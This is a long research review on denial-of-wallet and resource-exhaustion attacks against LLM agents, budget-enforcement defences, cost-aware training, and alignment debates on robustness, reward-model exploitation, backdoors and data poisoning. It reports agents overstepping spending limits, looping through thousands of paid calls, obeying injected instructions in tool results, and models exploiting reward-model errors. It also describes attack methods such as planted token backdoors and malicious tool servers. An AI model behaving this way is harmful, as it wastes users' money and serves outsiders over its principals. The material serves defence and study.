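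These agents had accurate information about the process, so a mistaken belief does not explain why they kept checking. They were following an instruction that most people would interpret with cost in mind. An employee who had checked the directory a dozen times would probably report that it was still updating and ask whether to wait.

### False errors and other loops

An error message gives an agent a plausible reason to try again, so an attacker might send false ones. In the clearest test, Chen and colleagues made between one and four tool calls per task return a false timeout. With four false timeouts, an undefended agent using Qwen3.8-Flash consumed 22% more tokens (218,300 instead of 179,400), and its success rate fell from 76% to 43%. The false errors therefore hurt task success more than they increased token use. But a malicious tool could return errors indefinitely, and a test with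 at most four doesn't measure how many tokens an agent would then consume.

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which researchers often cite on this subject, added an instruction to the user's request to repeat the previous action many times. This raised the failure rate of simulated agents based on GPT-3.5 from 15.3% to 59.4%, and of those based on GPT-4 from 9.1% to 32.1%. The study measured failed tasks rather than cost. The instruction was much less effective when placed outside the user's request. It trapped a working email agent in 20% of tests when hidden in an email, and never trapped a data-analysis agent when hidden in a data file.

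Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, used an automated search to find prompts that make agents fill up a computer's memory or disk. They found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. One agent limited the time for each download and the number of turns in each conversation but never deleted the downloaded files, so an attacker could start new conversations until the disk was full. As with tokens, the limits on each step and session did not limit total use.

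Later attacks adapt the misleading text to the task. In the examples in *LoopTrap* (2026), agents easily dismissed generic text, but text that mentioned the task's subject and proposed further checks made them take two to four times as many steps.

Some agents can loop without an attacker because of how their developers wrote them. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 public code repositories for loops that repeat expensive actions with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, but the scan does not show how often the loops run out of control in use. In one loop, the program called the model again for as long as the model requested another web search, and it added every exchange to the history. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) describes how failed tool calls can have the same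 effect when the software adds the history and instructions to the prompt again after each failure.

### Accidents in 2026

The losses reported in 2026 were accidents. In *AI makes mistakes, too* (July 2026), the journalist Reed Albergotti described how OpenAI's Codex agent repeatedly reviewed the same data while he was travelling. His account automatically bought more credit, $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day. The bill came to just under $500, and OpenAI's customer service did not refund it.

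Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a much larger case, reported by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial company used an agent to correct errors in its accounts. The agent came across a damaged record, and the tool that should have reformatted it failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000 and disrupting live transactions. This is an error-induced loop like the one Chen and colleagues tested, except that the error was real and nothing stopped the agent after four attempts.

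A third story shows how an expired cache can raise costs, but its numbers are doubtful. 24tv.ua's *Розробник втратив тисячі доларів, залишивши ШІ-помічника працювати на всю ніч* repeats a Reddit user's claim that Claude Code ran up $6,000 overnight. The agent ran every 30 minutes, but the cache lasted only five, so each time the provider had to process a history of 800,000 tokens again. Even a full day at that rate would use only 38.4 million tokens, which would have to cost $156 per million to reach $6,000. That is about 50 times the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Dong and Lu's study. Either the loop ran for much longer than a night or some of the figures are wrong.

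No public report from 2026 appears to describe an attacker trapping someone's agent in a costly chain of tool calls, so the evidence for such attacks is still experimental. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that attackers could exploit agents in this way, but it gives no example. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because if the agent still completes its task, the victim sees an unusually high bill, which a badly configured agent could also cause.

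## Limits on spending and what they protect

The accounting agent in Churchill's story kept making paid calls because no limit stopped it and its behaviour did not depend on their cost. Fixing either problem would have reduced the loss. In the formula for intended value, V − λR, an outside limit caps R whatever the agent does, while cost-aware training is meant to make the agent behave as if λ had the right value. A limit holds even on inputs that nobody foresaw, but it restricts useful spending as well as waste. Training might teach a model to distinguish the two, but what it learns may not carry over to an attacker's inputs.

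### Caps on calls, time and tool output

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, calls the general problem "unbounded consumption". One example in its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* is "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up pay-per-use charges until the provider can't afford them. OWASP recommends limits on input size, requests per user, the duration of resource-intensive operations and the total number of actions, but it doesn't specify how high to set them. It also advises developers to monitor for unusual use and design services to keep partly working under heavy load. SC Media reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks. The security company Invicti says the new entry focuses on cost asymmetry and on draining the resources of reasoning models.

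Each kind of limit leaves a gap that another has to cover. A cap of 16,000 tokens per reply and 100 model calls per task still allows 1.6 million output tokens. A limit of 120 seconds per tool call and 400 tool calls per task allows more than 13 hours, so a developer also needs a deadline for the whole task. *Bounded Autonomy*, by Chen and colleagues, used roughly these settings, with a deadline of 35 minutes. At the average price in Churchill's story, about $3.30 per call, 400 calls would have cost about $1,300 instead of $50,000.

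Limiting the size of tool results slows the growth of the history that the model rereads. In the earlier example of a 20-turn task, cutting the text added per turn from 2,000 tokens to 500 reduces the total input from 460,000 tokens to 175,000. But the limit also cuts off the long results that legitimate tools sometimes return.

A task budget counts the tokens from all of a task's calls together, so an attacker can't avoid it by spreading the waste over many small steps. It doesn't stop someone from starting more tasks, so OWASP's per-user quotas are still necessary.

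### How Bounded Autonomy enforces a budget

One bad step can use up a simple task budget, and software that restarts a failed task may give the task a new one. Chen and colleagues designed *Bounded Autonomy* to prevent both problems. A trusted program called the host manages the task, and every model or tool call passes through a part of the host called the gateway.

Before the agent starts, the host loads a fixed plan that divides the task into subtasks. For a flight change, these might be finding the booking, changing it and charging the difference. The plan sets the order of the subtasks and the tools allowed in each one. The agent can decide how to do a subtask, but it can't add subtasks, so it can't get more money that way.

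The host checks whether a subtask is complete, usually by looking at the underlying business records, and does not rely on reports from the agent or a tool. Once a subtask passes, the host unlocks the subtasks that depend on it and replaces the old conversation with a short set of facts. Any junk an attacker added to that conversation then stops using tokens.

Each subtask receives one token budget, once. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew it. The budget has to be larger than the expected spending because the gateway reserves enough for the worst case before every call:

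reservation = input tokens + maximum output tokens

budget needed = the largest value, over all calls, of (tokens used so far + reservation for the next call)

Suppose a subtask takes three calls, with inputs of 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and each reply is 1,000 tokens. If replies may be up to 16,000 tokens, the reservations for the three calls are 20,000, 22,000 and 24,000 tokens. The agent has used 12,000 tokens before the third call, so it needs a budget of 36,000, although the whole subtask uses only 21,000. An attacker who stretches the last reply to the maximum length can use the other 15,000.

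Chen and colleagues estimate the budget from harmless training runs. They take the most demanding subtask of each training task, find the budget that covers 95% of these, correct it using tasks held out from the estimate, and add 2%. Every subtask handled by the same model in the same area of business starts with this budget, and a subtask gets more only if its first request is unusually large. Easy subtasks therefore get much more than they need.

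After each call, the gateway records the actual use and returns the rest of the reservation. It refuses any call whose worst-case use would exceed the remaining budget, so total use cannot exceed the task's overall cap. It also freezes a subtask when it detects repeated identical calls, repeated errors or a lack of progress.

A frozen subtask may get another attempt, funded from a recovery pool that holds 10% of the task's overall cap. All subtasks share this pool and a limit of three attempts, and the pool is never refilled. These limits prevent an attacker from repeatedly causing failures to get fresh budgets. For each attempt, the host rebuilds the agent's context from verified facts and leaves out the results it has isolated.

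### Results with and without an attack

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 tasks in areas such as airline bookings, shopping and telephone support. The comparison agent had the same plan of subtasks but no budgets or independent checks. On harmless tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents succeeded 76% of the time, and the defence increased token use by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. Results varied more within single areas. Qwen's success rate fell by five percentage points in shopping and rose by ten in airline bookings, but each change amounts to about two tasks.

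These overhead figures exclude the tokens used in the training runs that set the budgets. They also exclude the overhead of dividing tasks into subtasks, because both agents did that, and the time taken by the extra checks.

The attacks were fixed in advance and came through tool results, tool errors or text added after a tool call. At the highest setting of each attack, the results for Qwen were:

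| Attack | Tokens, undefended | Tokens, defended | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text after up to four tool calls | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points higher than defended | 3 points lower than undefended |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence worked best against the oversized result, cutting token use by 77%. A plain limit on the size of tool results might achieve most of that, but Chen and colleagues did not test an agent with only simple caps. The defence saved just 5% against false timeouts, because four errors add few tokens. With DeepSeek, it also saved the most on oversized results, about 74%, but the defended agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one at the highest setting of each of the three attacks.

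Without the recovery pool, the budgets turned many attempts to waste tokens into failed tasks. The defended Qwen agent completed between 21% and 31% of tasks under the three attacks, averaged over all settings. With the pool, it completed 55% to 64% and used less than 40% of the pool.

None of these attackers adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew the thresholds could vary each call enough to avoid detection and stay just inside the budget, or use up the three recovery attempts. The overall cap would still hold, because its proof covers any behaviour by the agent, but the success rates in the table might not.

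### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes that nobody can tamper with the host or bypass the gateway, and that the model provider counts tokens correctly and enforces the maximum reply length. A company that runs its own customer-service agent can arrange most of this. Someone who installs an assistant on a laptop and gives it the password to a paid service may not be able to, because the assistant could bypass the gateway by calling the service directly.

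The host must also be able to check whether each subtask is complete. This is easy for a refund, which the host can look up in the payment records. It is much harder for a literature review, which has no steps or test of completion set in advance. The scheme therefore fits routine office work better than the open-ended tasks on which an agent has most reason to keep searching.

Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only the tokens that models process. A paid tool that uses no tokens of its own doesn't count against the budget, although the gateway limits how many times the agent can call it.

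### The cost of a tight budget

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks. Of these, 900 need 50,000 tokens each, 90 need 150,000 and ten need 500,000. Tokens cost $3 per million, and each completed task is worth $10. With no attack and no budget, the bill is about $190. The company is considering three budgets:

| Budget per task | Honest tasks stopped | Maximum bill if every task is attacked |
|---|---|---|
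| 60,000 tokens | 100 | $180 |
| 200,000 tokens | 10 | $600 |
| 600,000 tokens | 0 | $1,800 |

With the tightest budget, the company loses $1,000 worth of honest work to save $37.50 in tokens. This budget also makes the attacker's job easier. An attack that adds 20,000 tokens to an ordinary task would cost the company six cents if the task finished. With a budget of 60,000 tokens, the same attack stops the task, and the company loses $10.

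The loosest budget, 600,000 tokens per task, stops no legitimate work, but it lets an attacker add up to 550,000 tokens, worth $1.65, to an ordinary task without changing the answer. If that happened on every task, the bill would be more than nine times its normal size. Lowering the budget to 200,000 tokens prevents up to $1.20 of waste on each attacked task, but it costs the company $91 in lost work over 1,000 tasks, after subtracting the savings on tokens. The lower budget is worthwhile only if attackers reach more than about 76 of those tasks and use as many tokens as they can on each.

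If a company could predict which ten tasks were hard, it could give only those a large budget. The prediction should use only text the attacker doesn't control, as with the limits on reasoning that Kumar and colleagues suggested.

### Training models to use less

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a 2025 study of how that model reasons, points out that the model's training reward neither penalised nor encouraged keeping to a length limit. Training therefore gave the model no incentive to learn this. The study also tried two new rewards on a smaller scale. One set a strict upper limit, and the other required the length to be close to a target, with an allowed gap that shrank from 600 to 100 during training. In one example afterwards, the reasoning included a check of whether it was still within the length budget.

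Other projects built on the same idea. *L1* (2025) trained a model to follow the length requested in the prompt, so that a user can trade accuracy for tokens. *BudgetThinker* (2025) added special tokens that help the model track its budget. The reward for length fell to zero once an answer was 25% over budget, which is 2,500 tokens for a budget of 2,000. Training began with a budget of 6,000 tokens and lowered it in stages to 2,000. The software also cut off the reasoning at the limit, so the system combined trained behavior with a cap enforced outside the model. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) taught a model to predict, before answering, the smallest budget a question needs. That could help with ordinary questions, but if the prompt contains an attacker's decoy, the model might predict a large budget.

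A penalty on length can also teach a model to give up too soon. For example, a model might receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0001 for each token. If another 4,000 tokens would raise its chance of solving a hard problem from 50% to 80%, they would add 0.3 to the expected reward and subtract 0.4, so training favours stopping. If a correct answer is worth $10, this penalty is equivalent to a price of $1,000 per million tokens, a hundred times GPT-5's price in the OverThink study. The model therefore learns to overestimate the cost of computation.

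*PACE* (2026) reports that length penalties often reduce performance as they shorten the output. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, attribute the damage to penalising individual tokens, and instead penalise whole segments of reasoning. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) varies the penalty with the role each part of the reasoning plays, and cites other work that varies it with how often the model solves a problem. All these methods try to remove wasted steps while keeping useful ones, a distinction that a fixed cap can't make.

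### Whether agents respond to prices and budgets

Developers could avoid retraining if agents spent sensibly once they knew the prices. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 304 tasks in which every action had a price in abstract units. A local search cost 18, a web search 70 and a call to a deep-research tool 260. Their ideal agent maximises V − λR, except that exceeding the budget counts as an infinite loss.

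On 115 tasks, the answer was available only through deep research, and the full sequence of steps cost about 322 units. With a budget of 202 units, GPT-5.4 never used the deep research tool, which was correct because the budget didn't cover the full sequence. It used the tool on one task with a budget of 370 units and on three with 644. GPT-5.4 made no tool calls at all in 64–79% of runs, so these results don't show that it avoided deep research because of the price.

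Another 72 tasks needed only a cheap search. Here the agents did react to the budget, by spending more when they had more:

| Agent's model | Average spent, budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

At the lowest budget, two of the three agents spent more than the limit on average. None of the tasks needed deep research, but Gemini used it on 1.4% of them at the two lower budgets and 19.4% at the highest. A larger budget should not change how much spending an easy question needs, so these agents seem to have treated the budget partly as a guide to how much to spend. Wu and colleagues ran each task once per budget and kept prices fixed, so the experiment measures sensitivity to budgets better than sensitivity to prices.

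Other tests also found that information alone was not enough. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), strong models received an update on their budget after every tool call but still often exceeded it through repeated retries and unproductive exploration. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compared the order in which models used a limited number of calls with how useful those calls were. The match was weak and got much worse as more calls were allowed.

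By contrast, *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents shown their remaining budget changed strategy and got better results with fewer resources. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro without this information used up its searches on a brute-force plan and failed. A count of remaining searches may be easier to use than a list of tools with different prices. That could explain some of the disagreement, but no experiment here compared the two directly.

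An agent also has to recognise when a task has become hopeless. Lin and colleagues replayed unfinished runs for five leading models and asked whether the task was still achievable. On runs that eventually failed, the models answered yes more than 70% of the time, even when the run had used 60% of its budget. Stopping whenever a model answered no would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking the question at every step also uses tokens, which these savings don't account for.

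Training improved some of these judgments. A small Qwen model's accuracy in predicting success on a puzzle game rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimates of the remaining cost improved less; the true figure fell within the predicted range 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. When Lin and colleagues tested trained models on a different task, the models kept only 17–36% of their score. This poor transfer is a bad sign for security, because an attacker's input may differ from the training data more than a new kind of honest task does.

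### Whether the savings survive an attack

No published study appears to have trained a model to reason briefly and then tested it against an adaptive resource attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* and found that most methods for shortening reasoning aim to reduce waste on ordinary inputs, and that few are designed to withstand an attacker.

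*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a model write words such as "Wait" or "But" after each step instead of finishing. The researchers searched for an embedding, a list of numbers, that had this effect when placed before a question. No ordinary word had numbers close enough to work, so the attacker had to plant a trigger by overwriting the numbers for one token and distributing the altered model. With that token in the prompt, four models reached the 4,000-token limit on every question. They normally used about 500 to 1,000 tokens on the easiest of the three sets of questions.

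The researchers then tried three existing ways to shorten reasoning. Two told the model to be brief, and the third made it skip its reasoning section. All the runs still reached the limit. This is strong evidence that asking for brevity cannot override this kind of backdoor, but none of the three methods changed the model's training. Most attackers also can't alter the victim's weights to plant such a backdoor.

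The OverThink results are more relevant to attacks through ordinary text. The decoys still worked at o1's lowest effort setting, so a model that reasons briefly on normal questions can still reason at length on an attacker's. Inputs that aren't malicious can also cause trouble. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models given a question with a missing premise tend to repeat the same reasoning when they should decline to answer.

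Cost-aware training could still make an attack harder, because the attacker would have to make each extra step seem worth the tokens it uses. To measure how much harder, researchers would have to repeat the search for decoys against the trained model, as they did with attackers in Go, and compare the added tokens before and after training. The amplification factor alone could mislead them. If training halves an ordinary task from 50,000 tokens to 25,000 and the budget stays at 200,000, the highest possible factor doubles from four to eight, even though an attack still can't push the total above 200,000 tokens.

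## What the attacks show about learned and intended objectives

A successful attack proves that a system behaves badly on some input, but not that it learned the wrong goal, because a system with the right goal can also make mistakes. The learned objective is only a description of behaviour, so a critic can always fit one to a failure afterwards. For example, "win at Go, except when a ring of stones is under attack" describes KataGo's results quite well. But if every failure counts as a wrong goal, the claim that a system learned the wrong goal is true by definition and predicts nothing. To be useful, the claim has to predict how the system would act if something changed, for example that it would keep failing after someone corrected its mistaken beliefs.

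Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, makes a similar distinction. In a talk from his time at OpenAI, he separates whether a system is trying to do what its user wants from how competent it is. He calls the first property intent alignment, a term he explains in an interview with Filan (2021).

### Three explanations and their tests

An attacked system may be pursuing the right end but misjudging the situation. It may be completing the task while giving no weight to a cost. Or it may be taking direction from someone who has no authority to give it. Each explanation points to a different part of the rule that an ideal agent would follow, which is to choose the action a that maximises

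E[V(a)] − λR(a)

A misjudgement distorts the expectation E. An ignored cost means λ is too low. An attacker who gets the agent to obey replaces the user's V with a different one.

One observed action isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that success is worth $10 to an agent and one more check costs $0.50. With λ = 1, the agent runs the check if it wrongly believes that doing so will raise its chance of success by 0.06, which is worth $0.60. A second agent correctly estimates the increase at 0.001, which is worth $0.01, but it also runs the check because it has λ = 0.001 and so counts the cost as only $0.0005. A third agent runs the check because it is following an instruction on a web page.

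The agents differ once an experimenter changes the situation:

| Change | Misjudges the situation | Ignores the cost | Obeys the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the agent's estimate of the gain | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Raise the price of a check to $1 | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Remove the instruction but leave the facts | Continues | Continues | Stops |

In real systems, one attack can work in several ways at once. An agent may also obey a web page because it mistakes the page's text for a message from the user. An experimenter can test for this by truthfully labelling the text as a stranger's. If the agent still obeys, the cause is not confusion about who wrote the text.

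The remedies also differ. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) likens prompt injection to memory corruption, an old class of software attack, because in both cases the attacker is largely free to write any valid input. The paper says the best protection against memory corruption is to use programming languages that prevent it, or else to spend a great deal of time proving the code correct. By analogy, a developer whose agent obeys strangers might do better to restrict what outside text can control than to improve the agent's judgement or teach it about prices.

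### The ring attack as a misjudgement

KataGo's losses to the ring attacker fit the first explanation, because KataGo rated its losing moves as winning until shortly before the capture. More search often led it to a correct move, and retraining on ring positions stopped its losses to the original attacker, although neither changed what counted as a win.

There is little evidence for the other two explanations here. Losing the ring loses the game, which KataGo's training penalised, and an opponent in Go can only place stones, not give orders. If KataGo had rated the ring as doomed and still chosen not to save it, that would have been evidence of a different goal. However, extra search did not correct every mistake. Where it failed, a researcher could replace the network's evaluation of the ring with the correct one and see whether the search then saves the ring.

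KataGo also misjudged the game in the early-pass attack, since it had received the scoring rules as an input and still predicted a win. This attack looks more like a dispute about objectives because some Go players thought KataGo had played as its users would want.

### A resource attack that fits two explanations

Zhou and colleagues built a tool server that withheld its answer until the agent had written long filler text. This attack is harder to classify. The agent may have been wrong about why the filler was necessary, but if it expected to get the answer by complying, that expectation was correct.

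The size of the bill doesn't show whether an agent ignored the cost either, because the answer may have been worth the money. At $10 per million output tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 60 cents. An agent that weighed costs perfectly would pay that for an answer worth $10 if it had no cheaper way to get one, but not for one worth 10 cents. Zhou and colleagues did not give the answers a value, so their amplification factors alone can't show that the agents ignored the cost.

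Two changes to the experiment would help show why the agent follows the long procedure. The first is to offer a second tool that returns the same answer in one call, and to tell the agent so. An agent that had treated the long procedure as necessary would switch. One that gave no weight to tokens would have no reason to prefer either tool, and one that was following the server's instructions would keep using the first. The second change is to word the server's requirement as a statement of fact instead of a command. If compliance then fell sharply, the command wording had accounted for much of it.

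Existing results only hint at why agents comply with these attacks. In Dong and Lu's version, some agents wrote scripts to produce the filler, which suggests they were not wholly indifferent to effort. But they still carried out every step in the malicious skill, and a model may write a script for repetitive text because programmers usually do. In tests with stated prices and budgets, many agents also responded to them weakly or in the wrong way. The most likely explanation is that agents both obey too readily and give too little weight to cost, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

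*OverServe* comes closer to isolating the objective because the tool it added returned accurate information. The customer who asked the agent to wait also had authority to set the task, though perhaps not to spend the software company's money without limit.

### Why good average performance gives no worst-case guarantee

In 2018 Christiano argued that a powerful system needs to do more than perform well on average over its training examples, because it might quickly cause irreversible damage. He said it must never fail too badly, even in new conditions or when the chance of failure is small. He considered the difficulty of meeting this requirement one of the most likely reasons that systems built with current machine-learning methods might be impossible to align.

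A simple bound shows how an average guarantee weakens when conditions change. Let K be the largest factor by which any input has become more common since training. Then

failure rate in new conditions ≤ K × failure rate in training

If the failure rate in training was one in a million and no input has become more than ten times as common, the new rate is at most one in 100,000. Ordinary change weakens this guarantee gradually, but an attacker can remove it completely by always sending an input that used to appear once in a trillion. That input is now a trillion times as common, so the upper bound on the failure rate is a million, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed one.

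Christiano divided worst-case failures into two kinds. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, perhaps behaving erratically or serving an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues an unintended goal. Christiano compared benign failures to security vulnerabilities and thought they could be catastrophic when the stakes are high, but he did not think developers could or needed to eliminate all of them. Malign failures worried him more because they consistently favour whatever goals failing AI systems tend to have, at the expense of human values.

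KataGo's ring losses are benign failures in this sense. When an agent skilfully carries out an attacker's instructions, that is probably a benign failure too, even though it looks malign to the victim, because the agent has no consistent goal of its own and serves whichever outsider reaches it.

An ignored cost falls near the boundary between incompetence and acting against what a person wants, which Christiano admitted was blurred. In his example, a system predicts a person's preferences slightly wrongly, then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. The error starts as incompetence, but the search turns it into a plan at odds with the person's wishes. Similarly, an agent that ignores the cost of computation wastes a few dollars if it can only call a search tool, but the same omission would matter much more if it could buy more computers. Christiano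 hoped to sharpen the boundary by aiming for systems that accept correction, but called that hope highly speculative.

He discussed three ways to prevent malign failures, including adversarial training. He illustrated its basic problem with a search that takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure, so searching a thousand times as long finds only about ten more. The real world is far more complex than any training procedure and will eventually produce some of the failures that the search missed.

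The second was verification, which means proving that no input causes a failure. Such proofs are extremely hard for large models, and they first require an exact definition of failure. One reader replied that adversarial training might meet the worst-case standard if the adversary had enough extra information, but that this would be very hard to confirm. The Go experiments had the same problem.

The third was to look inside the model. Christiano thought malign failures might be easier to find this way than benign ones, because a malign failure needs intelligence, and training develops intelligence only in the parts of the model that the training examples exercise. A developer could therefore look for the parts that could produce a malign failure while the model processes ordinary training data.

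Planted backdoors suggest a limit to this argument. The agents trained by Hu and colleagues ran an attacker's program with the same skills they used for ordinary computer tasks. Only the trigger that made them run it was unusual, and a trigger can be simple. Examining the model on ordinary data would reveal the skills but might well miss the trigger.

### When one learned system trains or judges another

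An exploitable model can also cause problems before release if it is used to train another model. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit whose staff worked on the Go attacks, discuss this risk in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Most proposals for aligning a powerful system rely on helper models to train or check it. If the main system can exploit a helper's errors, the proposal may fail.

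This happens in RLHF, the standard way to train a chatbot from human feedback. People rate sample answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In effect, training searches for inputs to the reward model that get a high score. Some will be good answers, and others will be failure inputs. The search needs no hostile intent, and the FAR.AI researchers note that the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid optimisation process. When the search finds an error in the reward model, the chatbot learns to exploit it and continues to give the same kind of answer after training, when the reward model is no longer used.

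This route could also produce an ignored cost without any attack. If the people rating answers never see what the tokens cost, their ratings do little to train the reward model to penalise waste, and the chatbot in turn isn't trained to avoid it.

How much the main system exploits a helper depends on its ability and incentive to do so. The FAR.AI researchers subjectively rate the risk as high for training on a reward model, because the main system benefits directly from every error in that model. They rate it as low to medium for training a system to imitate human examples and for tools that only inspect the finished system. If developers use an inspection tool's results to decide which training runs to abandon, they still create some pressure towards systems that fool the tool.

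They also gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. Their lenient standard for "solved" allowed attackers to divert even most of a system's resources for a time, if this did no permanent harm and the attackers eventually ran out of new methods. The problem could therefore count as solved even if many of the resource attacks measured so far still worked.

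A reader of the essay objected that ordinary RLHF does not need a robust reward model. When the chatbot exploits an error in the reward model, people mark down the resulting answers, and the reward model learns from the correction. It only has to be accurate about the answers the chatbot currently gives. On this view, poor robustness amounts to poor sample efficiency, so developers need more human ratings to get the same result. Larger models have tended to need fewer ratings, so the problem may shrink with scale.

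One of the essay's authors accepted part of this but thought the number of extra ratings could be enormous. For illustration, suppose the reward model's errors depend on 20 features of an answer, each present or absent. If the model learns about each feature separately, about 20 corrections may be enough. If people have to correct every combination, they need 2²⁰ corrections, or about a million. The author also pointed out that adversarial training with practical amounts of computation has left models vulnerable, and saw no reason why the corrections in RLHF would work better.

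Their disagreement depends largely on whether people can keep up. The author expected people to fall behind once developers trained models to do things beyond the abilities of both people and the original model, since that would take many more training steps. The reader replied that an exploited reward model would mostly make the product worse, and that companies would notice early and have good commercial reasons to fix it. That argument is persuasive for errors people can see, but collecting more ratings helps much less when an answer fools the raters too. The reader's original objection assumed that people themselves could withstand the AI's attempts to exploit them.

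### Whether training contains an adversary

Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, argued in 2019 that engineers build useful things by understanding how the parts work and putting them together deliberately, so a better understanding of AI makes systems more likely to do what people want. Ben Pace replied in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that this is not enough when something far more powerful is looking for ways to exploit the system. He considered AI research unusual because it aims to create optimisers of that kind. An ordinary bridge with a flaw may fall down, but Pace compared a flawed AI to a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can use them.

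Pace illustrates partial understanding with a prison where staff begin to watch the prisoners who work in one office block. The prisoners behave well there and dig an escape tunnel in another block. The staff get more useful work done, but the prison is no more secure. Likewise, a tool that reveals some kinds of bad reasoning in a model may only move that reasoning to places the tool can't reach.

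His argument requires that training can produce something like those prisoners. He relied on Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which suggests that training can lead to "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. A system seeking influence would have a reason to perform well in training, so a good score would not show whether a system had the intended goal. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems.

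Shah agreed that a system facing a powerful adversary needs security, but he thought trying not to build the adversary was a far better plan than building it and then trying to contain it. Developers would still need failures to be very rare, because a single random failure might create an adversary that resists correction. Shah's optimism assumed that AI would improve gradually enough for people to notice problems and respond. He wrote that his beliefs would change radically if he expected a sudden jump.

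This puts Shah closer to some advocates of security thinking than the exchange might suggest. *AI safety mindset*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, compares AI safety with computer security but also treats designing a non-adversarial system as the central difficulty. Both sides want to avoid the contest but disagree about how hard that is.

In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope objected more broadly to comparing alignment with security. A security defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn to avoid it. Pope argued that an alignment method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, does not look for ways round the method.

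Training one model with such a method carries a 1% risk, but an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and over 99% after 500. An attacker who learns from each try will usually need fewer tries.

Pope's argument assumes that nothing in training searches for the method's flaws, and that training has not already produced a misaligned system, which he agrees would be an adversary. The first assumption is weaker when a reward model supplies the score, because gradient descent then pushes towards that model's errors, whether or not any intelligence is behind it. Pope's critics argued more generally that training searches a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well, and that developers need a security mindset to choose a score for which the best-scoring programs are safe.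 Pope answered that stopping systems from gaming their instructions is the right research problem, and that large pretrained models have brought great progress on it.

Pope also denied that good values require perfect robustness. He argued that extreme pain or exhaustion could make any person act badly, and that people with good values try to avoid such situations. He expected an AI to do the same, and saw early signs of this in ChatGPT and GPT-4. Such avoidance could help against attacks a system can recognise, but it would have done little for KataGo, which rated its position as winning. It would also do little for agents facing the withheld-answer tool, since even the models monitoring them rarely flagged the attacks.

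Outside attackers settle part of this dispute. Pace's argument needs a capable opponent with other aims, and once a system is open to the public, people can be that opponent whatever the system has learned. Pope agrees, and cites users who craft inputs to make ChatGPT misbehave as real adversaries. Their success shows that exploitable flaws survive training, but it isn't evidence that training creates influence-seeking systems, which is the premise Shah and Pope doubt.

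Data poisoning lets an attacker influence training. Pope mentions it as a risk for models that keep learning from their users, but a model trained once on text from the open web is exposed too. An attacker who plants 250 documents doesn't need to adapt during training, because they have already chosen the documents to exploit how training works. A method that gives good results in 99% of training runs on clean data may therefore fail in nearly all runs on poisoned data.
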